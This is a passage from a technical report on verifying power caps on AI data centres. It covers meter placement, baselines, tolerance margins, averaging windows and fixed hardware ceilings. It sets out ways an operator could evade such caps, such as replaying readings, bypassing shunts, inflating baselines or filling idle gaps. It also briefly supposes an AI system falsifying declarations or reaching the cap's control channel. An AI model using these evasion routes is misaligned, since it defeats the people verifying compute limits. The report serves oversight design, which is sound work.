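| Accelerator's own sensor | About 10 readings a second | Usually within 5% before correction | Memory and other parts of the card | No extra hardware; operator's software reads it |
| Board supply cable | 5,000 a second in the Oxford tests | About 2% at 600 watts, 11% at 60 | The rest of the card, but not slot power unless metered separately | One sensor per card; verifier can own it |
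| Server inlet | 10 to 1,000 a second in the examples above | From a fraction of 1% to 2% | Processors, fans and conversion losses | One meter per server; verifier can own an added meter |
| Rack feed | Usually slower than a server meter | Depends on the meter | Other servers and network switches | Often already installed; operator usually controls it |
| Building feed | Often seconds or minutes apart | Depends on the meter | Cooling, backup power and everything else on site | Usually already installed for billing; utility or operator controls it |

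### Who controls the reading

An operator who controls a server's software can report a power figure without measuring anything. Gargiulo and Kulp describe how an operator could also replay readings recorded during authorised work while a hidden program runs. False readings can be perfectly realistic, so better data analysis would not help. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, use NVML readings to identify training, but their method assumes that a dishonest operator cannot disable, alter or replace the readings. They note that software alone cannot guarantee this.

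The chip maker also controls what the readings include. On NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU reading included the CPU's power as well. In *The Energy Blind Spot*, Panigrahy and Tyagi (2026) found that the firmware of a desktop AI computer built around NVIDIA's GB10 chip calculates CPU and GPU power separately, but the supported software reports only the GPU's power. NVIDIA said it had "no plans to expose CPU rail information". A verifier relying on built-in sensors would need the manufacturer's help to learn what each number covers.

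Servers also contain a management module that can report the board's power. In *Part II* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider replacing this module with a trusted version. The trusted version would be relatively easy to install, but an attacker may find its readings easier to fake because data going to and from the accelerator does not pass through it.

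An external probe that belongs to the verifier sends its readings without involving the operator's software. To lower the readings, the operator must change the wiring, tamper with the probe or use less power. This is an improvement, particularly against an AI system, but a human operator can still add a second supply cable. Some computer enthusiasts already bypass the shunt resistors on their graphics cards so that the cards underestimate their power draw and exceed their power limits. The same trick would work on an unprotected external meter that uses a shunt. The verifier therefore has to trace every supply path before recording a baseline and protect the installation afterwards. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their probe to need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

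*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that separate instruments are also difficult to deploy across large clusters. Panigrahy and Tyagi price a suitable monitoring chip at $2.50 per board, but installation, calibration and inspection would cost far more. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a complete guarantee system becomes a significant burden if it adds more than 1 to 2 percent to costs in ordinary use, or 5 percent where regulation requires it. On a hypothetical $30,000 accelerator, 1 percent would be $300.

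A verifier-owned meter at each server inlet, checked against the accelerators' own sensors, is probably the best compromise for existing machines. If the readings are accurate, those from a server's eight GPUs cannot add up to more than the inlet reading. If the GPU readings are much too low, the rest of the server will appear to use an implausibly large amount of power. The comparison therefore limits how far an operator can falsify the built-in readings, but it does not make them trustworthy, because a small discrepancy can be hidden within the normal variation in fan and processor power. It also helps to identify which accelerator caused an increase.

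### Commissioning a machine

Supercomputer centres already test new machines in a way that a verifier could adapt. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger et al., 2026) describes a system that runs the same programs on every machine when a cluster enters service and repeats them weekly or after maintenance. It records the installed software before each test, and the power, clock speed and temperature during the test. Because the test programs stay the same, a change in the results points to the hardware or its environment. The system is meant to find slow or failing parts and reads GPU power through nvidia-smi, so a verifier would need to add its own meter.

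The record first lists each accelerator's model, serial number, firmware and driver versions, and power and clock settings, along with the cooling system, the meter and the meter's position. A power rating alone cannot identify a chip. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* notes that the module versions of the H100 and H200 are both rated at 700 watts and that NVIDIA describes the H200 as a drop-in replacement. An operator could therefore swap one for the other without changing the machine's rated power.

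Kimpson and colleagues measured the idle draw of one A100 before any program had opened it, with a program open, with data loaded, immediately after heavy work, and after a minute of cooling. They took five readings in each state. The lowest was 62.9 watts, from the cold card, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after heavy work. Over the next four readings, the draw fell to 76.5 watts. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) gives the idle draw of another A100 as 76.7 watts, which is within this range but almost 20 watts below the top.

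The verifier then runs agreed programs at several levels of load, from light inference to the heaviest training job the operator expects to declare. The agreement has to specify the input data too, because the values affect the power draw. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) used random data to push H100s and H200s towards their highest draw, and tested them under power limits from 200 to 700 watts in steps of 100. A verifier could run a similar series of tests to find the highest draw, but it should also run the declared programs on realistic data to measure how much power they normally use.

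Each run has to last long enough for short fluctuations to average out and for the temperature to settle. *PACER* found that while a language model reads its input during inference, the arithmetic per byte of memory traffic varies more than a hundredfold between steps that last less than a millisecond. The verifier should repeat the longer runs at the coolest and warmest temperatures at which the data centre operates, with all the accelerators in a server working at once. *Lit Silicon* (2025) found that uneven heating within a server can amplify the differences between GPUs doing identical work, an effect that testing them one at a time would miss.

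For every program and temperature, the record should keep the mean, the highest and lowest averages over the cap's averaging period, and the differences between repeated runs. *ClusterBench* stores only the average power for each run, which may be enough to find a faulty component but leaves out the peaks that could cause a false trip. Similarly, using only the median of the A100's readings in each idle state would have reduced the uncertainty about overhead from 41.2 to 23.9 watts. A limit based on those medians might then stop a compliant machine that had just finished a heavy job.

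Finally, both parties sign the record digitally and keep copies. The record should include cryptographic hashes of the test programs and data, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the files, so that either party can repeat the test years later. Kimpson and colleagues kept a similar log of their experiments, including each card's identifier and hashes of the model data. A digital signature proves who approved the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the measurements were taken honestly, so an inspector should attend the tests and take the readings from the verifier's meter.

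### Why each accelerator needs its own baseline

A baseline measured on one accelerator may not fit every other card in a cluster, though copying it would save a great deal of work. Kimpson and colleagues found a difference of only 2 to 3 percent between the A100s they compared, which gives copying some support, but they tested too few cards to reveal much about the rare exceptions in a cluster of thousands.

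Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, tested more than 90 percent of the GPUs in each of five large clusters. Performance varied by 8 percent on average between supposedly identical GPUs, even excluding outliers, and the slowest GPUs took up to one and a half times as long as a typical one. In Longhorn, an air-cooled cluster of 416 NVIDIA V100s, temperatures differed by more than 30°C while every GPU ran the same matrix multiplication. Some GPUs drew only about 250 watts, although their limit was 300. Water cooling reduced the temperature differences but not the variation in power or performance. These were older chips, but Ujeniya and colleagues found performance differences of up to 5 percent in newer clusters, compared with less than 1 percent between repeated tests of the same component.

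Chips that differ in speed may draw the same power, because a GPU under heavy load lowers its clock and voltage to stay within its power limit. A less efficient chip does less work at that power, so the same cap allows more computation on an efficient chip. Individual baselines do not remove this inequality, but they stop an operator from using the extra room that a common baseline gives to a chip with an unusually low draw. If the common baseline is 300 watts and the margin is 10 percent, a chip that normally draws 250 watts has 80 watts to spare, compared with 25 watts under its own baseline.

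Differences between GPUs are stable enough to be worth recording. *PAL* (2024) reports that slow GPUs remain slow over time and that temperature does not fully explain why. It also reports that the variation depends on the program, so one correction factor per chip would not be enough.

### How a baseline goes wrong

An operator that wants room for undeclared work has a reason to inflate the baseline. It could choose data that takes a lot of energy to process, install inefficient software for the test, or secretly run an additional program. Poor paperwork can also inflate the baseline unintentionally. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* had a figure of 180 kilowatts for the site whose actual draw it estimates at 68 kilowatts. It concludes that the higher figure was probably the capacity of the electrical system, including room for expansion. A baseline of 180 kilowatts would have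 let the site more than double its power use without triggering the cap.

Using different meters for the baseline and for enforcement can also let a chip exceed its intended cap undetected. Suppose a chip actually draws 700 watts during commissioning, but the first meter reads 5 percent high and records 735. With a 10 percent margin, the limit becomes 808.5 watts. If the second meter reads 5 percent low, the chip can draw 851 watts before it reaches that limit. If the first meter had stayed in place, its error would have affected the baseline and later readings by the same percentage, and the cap would have taken effect at the intended 770 watts. The verifier should therefore keep the same meter where possible, or compare the old and new ones under load before replacing it.

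A baseline that covers too few workloads is more likely to cause false trips. A company might commission a cluster for inference and later use it, with permission, to fine-tune a model that keeps the chips busier. Adding the fine-tuning program to the baseline solves the problem, whereas raising the limit for every program would allow the others more power than they need.

Even a good baseline becomes outdated. If a V100 draws only 250 watts because it is too hot, repairing the cooling may return it to its normal 300 watts and put it over a 275-watt limit. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) predicts that liquid cooling could let H100s sustain higher clock speeds and draw more power, but calls for controlled tests of the same machines under different cooling. Ageing can also change performance, and a verifier would need to test the same chips repeatedly to learn how much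 it changes their power draw.

Software updates can change a GPU's own power reading even if the actual power stays the same. Yang and colleagues found that on many NVIDIA GPUs, though not the A100, one driver update in 2023 changed the averaging period of the standard power reading from one second to 100 milliseconds, and a later update changed it back. Such changes would not affect an external meter, but updates to the programs the GPU runs can still change the actual power draw.

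The agreement should specify in advance which changes require new measurements. One possible set of rules is:

| Change | New measurement |
|---|---|
| Replaced accelerator, power supply or meter | The full procedure for that machine |
| New firmware, driver or power setting | Idle states and reference programs, with built-in readings compared against the verifier's meter |
| Changed cooling | Reference programs across the new temperature range |
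| New declared program | That program on realistic data |
| No reported change | A short test every week, with occasional tests at unannounced times |

Frequent baseline updates make gradual cheating possible. If each new baseline is 2 percent higher than the last, ten updates raise the limit by 22 percent, although no single change looks suspicious. The verifier should compare each new record with both the original and the previous one, and require an explanation for the total increase. It should also compare machines with one another, because software is the likely cause if every machine changes after an update, while a change in only one machine needs a closer look.

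### One peak figure or a limit that follows the work

The simplest baseline is the highest power draw recorded during approved work. The controller stores one number for each machine and needs no information about what is running. That protects commercial secrets and avoids relying on a declaration that the operator, or an AI system using its passwords, could falsify. But a machine doing light work can use all the remaining power for something else.

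A limit that follows the declared work leaves less room. For an A100 running 16-bit work at 10 percent of its capacity, the highest energy per operation and the highest overhead that Kimpson and colleagues allow for give a limit of

2.19 picojoules × 31.2 trillion operations a second + 101 watts = 169 watts

At the lowest energy per operation and the lowest overhead, the same declared work would draw about 94 watts, leaving 75 watts for undeclared work under the calculated limit. A limit fixed at the card's 400-watt rating would leave 306 watts. The calculated limit loses this advantage as the declared load grows, and above about 44 percent of capacity it exceeds the card's rating, so the controller would need to apply the lower of the two limits.

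The verifier has to confirm that the declared work ran. It also has to either receive the declarations in time to adjust the limit or check them afterwards against a stored power record. One baseline per program seems practical for a data centre that runs the same few models for months. A research cluster that runs new code every day would need constant updates, and its operator would probably insist on a single peak figure.

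## Setting the tolerance margin and the averaging time

A narrow tolerance margin causes false trips on legitimate work, while a wide one lets undeclared work raise the power draw without setting off the cap. Averaging the readings over a longer time reduces random errors, which allows a narrower margin. It does not remove lasting errors or stop an operator from running undeclared work on machines that would otherwise be idle, which is usually the larger loophole.

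### False trips in a large cluster

Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 accelerators and compares one reading per second from each with its limit. All of them are running approved work exactly at their baselines. The readings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percent. With a margin of 5 percent, an upward error of 2.5 standard deviations or more causes a false trip, which happens in about 0.62 percent of readings. The cluster produces 864 million readings a day, so there would be about 5.4 million false trips a day, and the average accelerator would lose power every two or three minutes.

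The general formula is

false trips per day = N × (86,400/T) × Q(m/σ)

Here N is the number of accelerators, T the number of seconds between comparisons, m the margin, and σ the standard deviation of the error. Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed error is more than x standard deviations too high. A 10 percent margin gives about 250 false trips a day, and a 12 percent margin (six standard deviations) gives about one.

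With a 12 percent margin, a single accelerator would have a false trip about once in 32 years, while a cluster of 100,000 would have eight or nine a day. Widening the margin to about 12.7 percent would reduce that to one a day, because very large errors are so rare in a normal distribution. Real meters are less predictable, and a few faulty sensors could cause more false trips than the formula gives for the whole cluster.

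### What averaging removes

If the controller averages 60 readings before each comparison, independent errors largely cancel, and the standard deviation falls by a factor of √60, from 2 percent to about 0.26 percent. The controller also makes only 14.4 million comparisons a day. A margin of 1.4 percent would then cause fewer than one false trip a day. The table also shows what happens if every accelerator runs steadily at 3 percent above its baseline.

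| Margin | Averaging time | Readings over the limit per day, approved work only | Readings over the limit per day, every accelerator 3% high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 second | 5.4 million | 137 million |
| 10% | 1 second | 250 | 201,000 |
| 12% | 1 second | 1 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 1 minute | Practically none | Practically none |
| 1.4% | 1 minute | Fewer than 1 | Nearly all 14.4 million |

Random noise makes it harder for an operator to stay just below a limit, because it sometimes pushes a reading over. Averaging removes that risk. With a one-minute average and a 5 percent margin, an operator could keep every machine 3 percent above its baseline indefinitely. A verifier that lengthens the averaging time should therefore also narrow the margin.

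A longer averaging time also delays the response. Under a one-day average with a 5 percent margin, a site with spare machines could double its usual draw for 72 minutes before the cap took effect. This is a serious weakness if an AI system could do damage within an hour. The delay matters much less for a threshold on total training computation, because the excess energy in a day cannot exceed 5 percent of the baseline.

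Averaging works less well when consecutive readings share an error. If each error persists for ten seconds, a minute contains only six independent values, and the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.8 percent instead of 0.26 percent. If the errors last for months, averaging does not help. If each of the 10,000 meters developed a fixed error after the verifier recorded the baselines, again with a standard deviation of 2 percent, about 62 meters would read more than 5 percent too high and would keep tripping on normal work, however long the averaging time. About 62 others would read more than 5 percent too low, and an operator who found them could use the extra room until someone recalibrated them.

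The built-in GPU sensors that Yang and colleagues tested have lasting errors of this kind, specific to each card. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) found a lasting error across an entire 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs. The power supplies in the racks consistently read higher than an oscilloscope and the sensors on the electrical panels, even though each supply averaged its readings over one second. The engineers corrected for this by using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which came closest to the panel sensors. This works for a company measuring its own machines, but a verifier should not copy it, because a 70th percentile ignores the highest 30 percent of readings. An operator could therefore run undeclared work for almost 18 seconds of every minute with little effect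 on the result.

Errors that many machines share are also a problem for meters that cover a whole site. When one meter covers 10,000 accelerators, independent variations of 2 percent in each accelerator's draw average out to 0.02 percent of the total. But if hot weather raises every server's draw by 1 percent because the fans work harder, the total rises by 1 percent, as much as 100 accelerators use.

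Averaging does not lower the hidden-compute bound either. Kimpson and colleagues already exclude random meter noise from the bound, because measuring for longer removes that noise.

### Spikes and training cycles

A GPU can briefly exceed its rated power when a program switches from light to heavy arithmetic faster than the chip can lower its clock. *PACER* measured these spikes on AMD's MI300X, which is rated at 750 watts. In AI workloads, about 80 percent of the spikes were between 1.0 and 1.2 times the rating, and fewer than 1 percent reached the maximum of 1.7 times, or 1,275 watts. Each measurement was an average over one millisecond, so shorter spikes may have gone higher.

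Designers of AI hardware expect this. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that sets standards for data centre equipment, specifies how far an accelerator may exceed its rated power and for how long:

| Duration | Highest permitted draw |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 microseconds | 2 × rated power |
| Up to 2 milliseconds | 1.7 × |
| Up to 5 milliseconds | 1.5 × |
| Up to 10 milliseconds | 1.25 × |
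| Up to 20 milliseconds | 1.1 × |
| Indefinitely | 1 × |

An accelerator's average power over one second must also stay within its rated power. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes a Meta platform with a larger allowance of 1.36 times the rated power over 50 milliseconds. Meta uses this allowance deliberately, and some short programs run up to a third faster as a result. A brief spike above the rated power is therefore weak evidence that an operator is hiding something.

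Whether a spike causes a false trip depends on how the sensor measures power. A two-millisecond spike to 1.7 times normal power adds 5.6 percent to a reading averaged over 25 milliseconds, enough to exceed a 5 percent margin. Averaged over a full second, it adds only 0.14 percent. The controller needs a true average, because a meter that takes one instantaneous sample each second will sometimes sample during a spike and record it as the whole second's draw.

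*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) criticises existing power capping for acting on smoothed readings, which miss the short events that strain equipment. Smoothing is an advantage when the cap is meant to limit computation, because a short spike uses little energy and adds little computation. A separate, faster device has to protect the wiring.

Training also causes slower swings. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes GPUs falling from peak power to idle within milliseconds when they exchange results, save their progress, or start and stop. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that the swings repeat at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. It estimates that 100,000 H100s working in step could change grid load by about 67 megawatts. Metering more machines together does not smooth out swings that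 happen at the same time.

In the same study's model, an H100 draws 700 watts while computing and about 100 while idle, and it computes for 80 percent of each cycle, so its average is 580 watts. If one cycle takes seven seconds, a ten-second average covers one full cycle plus three more seconds, and it can be anywhere from 532 to 616 watts depending on when it starts. The top of that range is 6 percent above the true average, so a 5 percent margin would cause regular false trips on approved work. A one-minute average would be at most about 588 watts, or 1.4 percent above the true average. The averaging time should therefore cover many training cycles, and the verifier should recheck it whenever the operator declares a new kind of job.

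### How much computation fits inside the margin

Missed excess can add up to a great deal of computation. Take a site with 100,000 accelerators, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, and an operator who keeps the site's draw 5 percent above its baseline without tripping the cap. If computation scales with power, the extra work amounts to

0.05 × 100,000 × 4×10^14 = 2×10^18 operations a second

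Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the hidden work would come to 1.6×10^25 operations. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 58 days. An operator who could use all of a 12 percent margin would pass the threshold after 24 days.

Computation may not scale in proportion to power. A chip that is already running is already drawing its idle power, so an extra watt can support more operations than an average watt. Five percent of an A100's 400-watt rating is 20 watts. At the lowest energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured, 20 watts would power hidden work equal to 8 percent of the chip's peak 16-bit speed if the work were also 16-bit, or 13 percent if it used 8-bit integers. At the higher energy per operation they measured for a real language model, 20 watts would power only 2.5 percent. The estimate of 5 percent could therefore be too high or too low by a factor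 of two or more.

Whether the limit applies to each accelerator or to the whole site also matters. If the verifier sets a separate limit for each accelerator, the operator has to divide the hidden work into small slices across all 100,000. With one limit for the whole site, the operator could add 5,000 undeclared accelerators and use them only for hidden work. Training a large model is probably much easier on 5,000 dedicated chips than in spare moments on 100,000 busy ones. The difference is smaller for inference, because separate requests are easy to distribute.

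### Unused headroom

A site that declares a 70 percent load under a cap of 105 percent has 35 percentage points free. With the same 100,000 accelerators, that is enough for 1.4×10^19 undeclared operations a second. The operator would pass the EU's threshold in a little over eight days. In 90 days it could perform about 1.1×10^26 operations, more than the revoked US threshold.

Using the last five points might require extra chips or a heavier program than any in the baseline. Even without those five points, the site would pass 10^25 operations in under ten days. Narrowing the margin from 5 to 2 percent would still leave 32 points free. If the limit were based on the declared load instead, the same 5 percent margin would put it at 73.5 percent and leave only 3.5 points free. Negotiators would therefore gain much more from agreeing on how to declare and check the load than from arguing over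 the margin.

Even a data centre designed to use all its power has some headroom. At Meta's site, the planned load on each main switchboard averaged about 160 kilowatts below the switchboard's rating. Ardestani and colleagues put this at about 100 watts per GPU, or some 8 megawatts across the site. But 13 percent of the switchboards had less than 50 kilowatts to spare. If a verifier used the electrical ratings as the limits, the operator could use all of this headroom for undeclared work.

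Idle gaps between bursts of training also leave headroom. If the verifier bases a one-second limit on the H100's 700-watt peaks and adds 5 percent, the limit is 735 watts. The chip averages 580 watts, so an operator that filled every idle gap could raise the average by 155 watts, or 27 percent, without exceeding the limit.

Meta has shown that filling the gaps is practical. Its engineers run dummy calculations whenever the GPUs would otherwise be waiting, to protect the electricity grid from power swings. The dummy program can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows the training by less than 3 percent. Useful hidden work would probably slow the training more, because it would need memory that the dummy program avoids using. However, an operator that needs to smooth its power draw has a plausible excuse for using more energy. The verifier should record the baseline with the smoothing program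 both on and off, and require the operator to declare when it is running.

### Rules with more than one limit

A controller can combine a loose limit on short averages with a tight limit on total energy. For example, it might let one-minute average power rise 10 percent above the baseline but limit each day's energy use to 2 percent above what the declared work should need. Spikes and brief surges would not trip the cap. If an operator used the whole 2 percent every day, the 100,000-accelerator site would take about 145 days to reach 10^25 undeclared operations, compared with 58 days at 5 percent.

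The daily allowance cannot be much smaller than the meter's lasting error, which ranges from a fraction of 1 percent to 2 percent for the server meters described earlier. It should also expire at the end of each day. If the allowance were monthly and based on full load, a site that ran at 70 percent load for 20 days would save enough energy to run at the short-term limit for the remaining ten.

Circuit breakers use a more gradual rule, the trip curve, which allows a small excess for longer than a large one. According to Ardestani and colleagues, a panel feeding several racks may tolerate a 10 percent overload for 17 minutes but trips after 60 seconds at 40 percent. A main switchboard may trip after 60 seconds at only 15 percent. The parties to a power cap could base their curve on how much extra computation they are willing to let go undetected, rather than on how wires heat up.

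Meta uses this delay to keep its breakers from tripping. A program called Dimmer reads the power of each electrical device every second, averages it over seven seconds and starts slowing the GPUs when the average approaches 97 percent of the device's limit. An operator under a power cap could run a similar program to stay below the cap, and may lose relatively little performance by doing so. When Meta raised its GPUs' power limit from 960 to 1,020 watts, an increase of about 6 percent, performance improved by only 2 to 3 percent. A verifier can therefore insist on a fairly narrow margin and leave the operator to avoid false trips by running slightly below the cap, although the operator would reasonably object to trips caused by the verifier's own faulty meter.

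A small, steady excess can stay below every point on a trip curve. The controller can catch it by keeping a running total, a method factories use to detect machines drifting out of adjustment. Each minute, the controller takes the percentage by which the average exceeded the baseline, subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and adds the result to the total, which never falls below zero. The cap acts when the total reaches 10.

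A steady excess of 1 percent adds 0.5 points a minute and reaches the limit in 20 minutes, while a steady 5 percent excess reaches it in the third minute. A single minute at 8 percent adds 7.5 points, which disappear after 15 minutes at the baseline. An operator could still run 0.5 percent over indefinitely, but on the example site it would need about 19 months to reach 10^25 hidden operations. But lasting measurement errors also add up in a running total. A meter that drifts upward by 1 percent would trip the cap in 20 minutes, so this test seems better suited to starting an investigation than to cutting the power.

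Different limits can also trigger different responses. *Smart Throttling and Power Management for Compute Accelerators*, a published technical proposal, has two thresholds that slow AI accelerators by different amounts. The lower one could serve as a warning in a power cap. The proposal also adjusts the upper bound on power according to past spikes. A verifier should leave out this adjustment, because an operator could influence its own limit by controlling the spikes.

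### Italian household meters

Millions of Italian homes already have a meter that cuts off the electricity when a customer draws too much. The rules for these meters, set out in the Italian energy regulator ARERA's *Allegato alla Deliberazione n. 292/06*, allow a household to exceed its contracted power by up to 10 percent for an unlimited time. Above that, the meter must follow a trip curve, with a faster cut-off for a larger excess. It must also show a warning long enough for the customer to see it.

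RetiPiù, an electricity distributor, gives the details for a 3-kilowatt contract:

| Power draw | How long the customer can use it |
|---|---|
| Up to 3.3 kW | No time limit |
| Up to 4.2 kW | About three hours |
| Up to 14 kW | Two minutes |
| Above 14 kW | Less than two seconds |

At 4.2 kilowatts, the first warning appears after two minutes and another after 92 minutes. The power goes off after 182 minutes.

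An averaging rule can cut off a customer who has already complied. ASMB's *Il contatore elettronico*, another distributor's guide, describes a household with a 3-kilowatt contract that runs a heater and lights together at 3.7 kilowatts for three hours. The customer then turns off the heater, leaving only 0.9 kilowatts of lighting, but two minutes later the meter cuts the power because the average over the previous 90 minutes is still 3.67 kilowatts. An AI power cap could avoid this by acting only when both the long average and the latest short average are too high. The excess energy should stay on record, or an operator could escape the long-term limit by reducing power just before each check.

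The 10 percent tolerance has in effect become part of the contract. ARERA's *Impegno di potenza per clienti domestici* (2017), a presentation for consumer groups, treats each contracted kilowatt as 1.1 kilowatts of "available" power and notes that connection charges are based on the higher figure. A household with a 3-kilowatt contract can therefore use 3.3 kilowatts all the time without breaking any rule. The parties to an AI agreement should expect any permanent margin to become part of the allowance in the same way, and should set the baseline so that baseline plus margin is a level they can accept.

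Italian customers also pay for headroom. In 2017 each contracted kilowatt cost €23.86 a year, and the bill showed the highest quarter-hour average in each month. ARERA advised a household whose highest reading was between 2.3 and 2.7 kilowatts to choose a 2.5-kilowatt contract, which would save €11.93 a year compared with a 3-kilowatt one. A similar fee on each megawatt of permitted power could discourage AI companies from asking for inflated baselines. The fee would need to be large, since a company that wanted room for a secret training run would willingly pay household prices.

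ARERA's *Funzionalità che devono essere assicurate dai sistemi di smart metering* requires second-generation meters to measure power every second, alert a device in the home when a cut-off is imminent, and record the time and reason for each cut-off. A similar record would help a verifier tell a faulty meter from repeated attempts to find the limit. The household meters need to keep only the last ten events, which would be far too few for an AI data centre. The electricity distributor can also change the trip curve remotely. Although this is convenient for a household contract, it would be dangerous for a cap on an AI system that might gain access to the same channel.

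### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests larger than 150 kilotons. Neither side could predict the size of an explosion exactly, so they agreed on how to treat mistakes. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the agreement. "One or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, but either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would review each breach in case it was part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit. The agreement left the limit at 150 kilotons, whereas the Italian rule in practice raises its own limit by 10 percent.

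The two countries also had to estimate the size of each other's explosions from seismic waves. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined the errors in these estimates in 1988. Estimates of Soviet tests were often described as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that a test measured at 150 kilotons would almost certainly have been between 75 and 300 kilotons. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. OTA considered this normal, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would be measured as slightly larger.

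OTA also explained why random error gives a cheater little protection. The cheater cannot know whether the error will make a particular test look larger or smaller, and each additional test above the limit increases the chance that at least one will look like a clear violation. A systematic error is more useful to a cheater because it is the same in every test. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the rock under the main Soviet site, so analysts who ignored the difference would consistently overestimate the size of Soviet explosions. OTA's remedy was to calibrate the estimates with explosions of known size. Running a known program under the verifier's meter would serve the same purpose for a power cap.

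An AI agreement could tolerate a small number of breaches, but the number would have to reflect how often the meters take readings. In the cluster of 10,000 accelerators, a 10 percent margin on one-second readings produces about 250 false alarms a day. If the controller only recorded these alarms, a change in their number could reveal a very small excess. Raising every machine's draw by 0.5 percent would increase the count to about 880. However, the count would also rise to about 830 if the random error had a standard deviation of 2.1 percent instead of 2. The verifier could distinguish the two cases by checking the day's average, which would be 0.5 percent higher if the machines drew more power and unchanged if the readings only became noisier.

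## Adding a fixed ceiling that no setting can raise

The margins discussed so far are numbers stored in a controller, and anyone who gains access to it can change them. A fixed ceiling is a limit built into the chip or its power supply, so raising it means replacing a part. While the machine runs, the ceiling works without a baseline, a declaration of work or any interpretation of readings. But it restricts approved upgrades and undeclared work alike, and it stays the same as the chips and programs under it improve.

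### Ways to build a ceiling

The simplest ceiling is a power feed too small to carry more than the limit. A three-phase supply delivers at most √3 × voltage × current, so a 415-volt feed with a 100-amp breaker carries about 72 kilowatts. If a rack already draws 65 kilowatts, the operator can add only about 7 more without installing new cables and a new breaker, and an inspector can see that work.

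Ordinary data centre wiring limits power less tightly than this suggests. Many racks have two feeds, each able to carry the whole load if the other fails, so a rack using both could draw twice the intended limit. Breakers also tolerate overloads for a while, as Meta's switchboards do, and many large ones have an adjustable trip setting. A verifier would have to size the two feeds so that their combined capacity matches the limit, require breakers with a fixed trip setting, and assume the real ceiling is somewhat above the breakers' rating.

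Current-limiting parts can sit closer to the chip. A fuse melts when too much current flows, and a power supply with a fixed maximum output lowers its voltage or shuts down. These parts limit amps, so the power they allow depends on the voltage. A 20-amp limit allows 960 watts at 48 volts but 1,080 watts at 54, so an operator who could make that voltage change could draw 12.5 percent more power. The part also has to let brief spikes through. The Open Compute Project lets an accelerator draw twice its rated power for 20 microseconds, so a limiter that reacted instantly would have to be set at twice the rating, which is far too high to limit sustained power. A slow fuse works better because it responds to heat that builds up over seconds.

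Chip makers can also disable some of a chip's processing units at the factory, and they already do this to sell one design at several prices. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3080 and 3080 Ti graphics cards use the same chip design, with 68 units enabled on the 3080 and 80 on the 3080 Ti. The change is permanent if the maker cuts the units off physically, for example by blowing fuses in the chip, but not if firmware leaves them idle. Disabling units limits arithmetic speed more directly than it limits power. The 3080 Ti has 18 percent more units than the 3080 and 14 percent more peak speed in AI arithmetic, but its rated power is only 9 percent higher, partly because its clock is slightly slower.

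The remaining option is to restrict the links between chips. Ansari describes a proposal, developed from a US government request for comments, to limit data transfer between a chip and anything outside its approved pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. In *How to not build AGI* (Keep the Future Human, 2025), Anthony Aguirre suggests giving each chip a hardware-enforced list of the other chips it may connect to.

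At 1 gigabyte per second, one copy of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take about 33 minutes to cross the link. That is too slow for the usual way of training, in which chips exchange results every few seconds. But INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, was trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a copy of it would cross the link in 20 seconds. Ansari found no analysis of what link speed would prevent frontier training without restricting ordinary supercomputing.

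### Chips made slower for export

The main real examples of a static limit are the slower chips NVIDIA designed for China. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and link speed. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which did AI arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100 but had links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A year later, the United States dropped the link test and tightened the rules on computing speed, which ruled out the H800. NVIDIA's next export chip, the H20, had a peak 16-bit speed of 148 trillion operations per second, about 15 percent of the H100's.

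*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* classes export controls as a "static capability cap" because the limit takes effect at manufacture. It objects that a chip limited in this way cannot run frontier AI even when everyone agrees that it should. The limit is also hard to correct once chips are sold. The 2023 rules stopped further sales of the H800, but the ones already in Chinese data centres ran as fast as before.

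A customer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, unless electricity is limited too. Matching one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic takes almost seven H20s. At a rated 400 watts each, they draw about 2,700 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. A site under a fixed power ceiling would get only about a quarter as much arithmetic from H20s as from H100s. Inference is less affected, because it often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

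Ansari cites an assessment that export controls have been "mostly successful", although some chips reach restricted buyers through other countries. He also describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by pushing the rival to develop its own chips sooner. A permanent ceiling in imported accelerators would give a government the same incentive.

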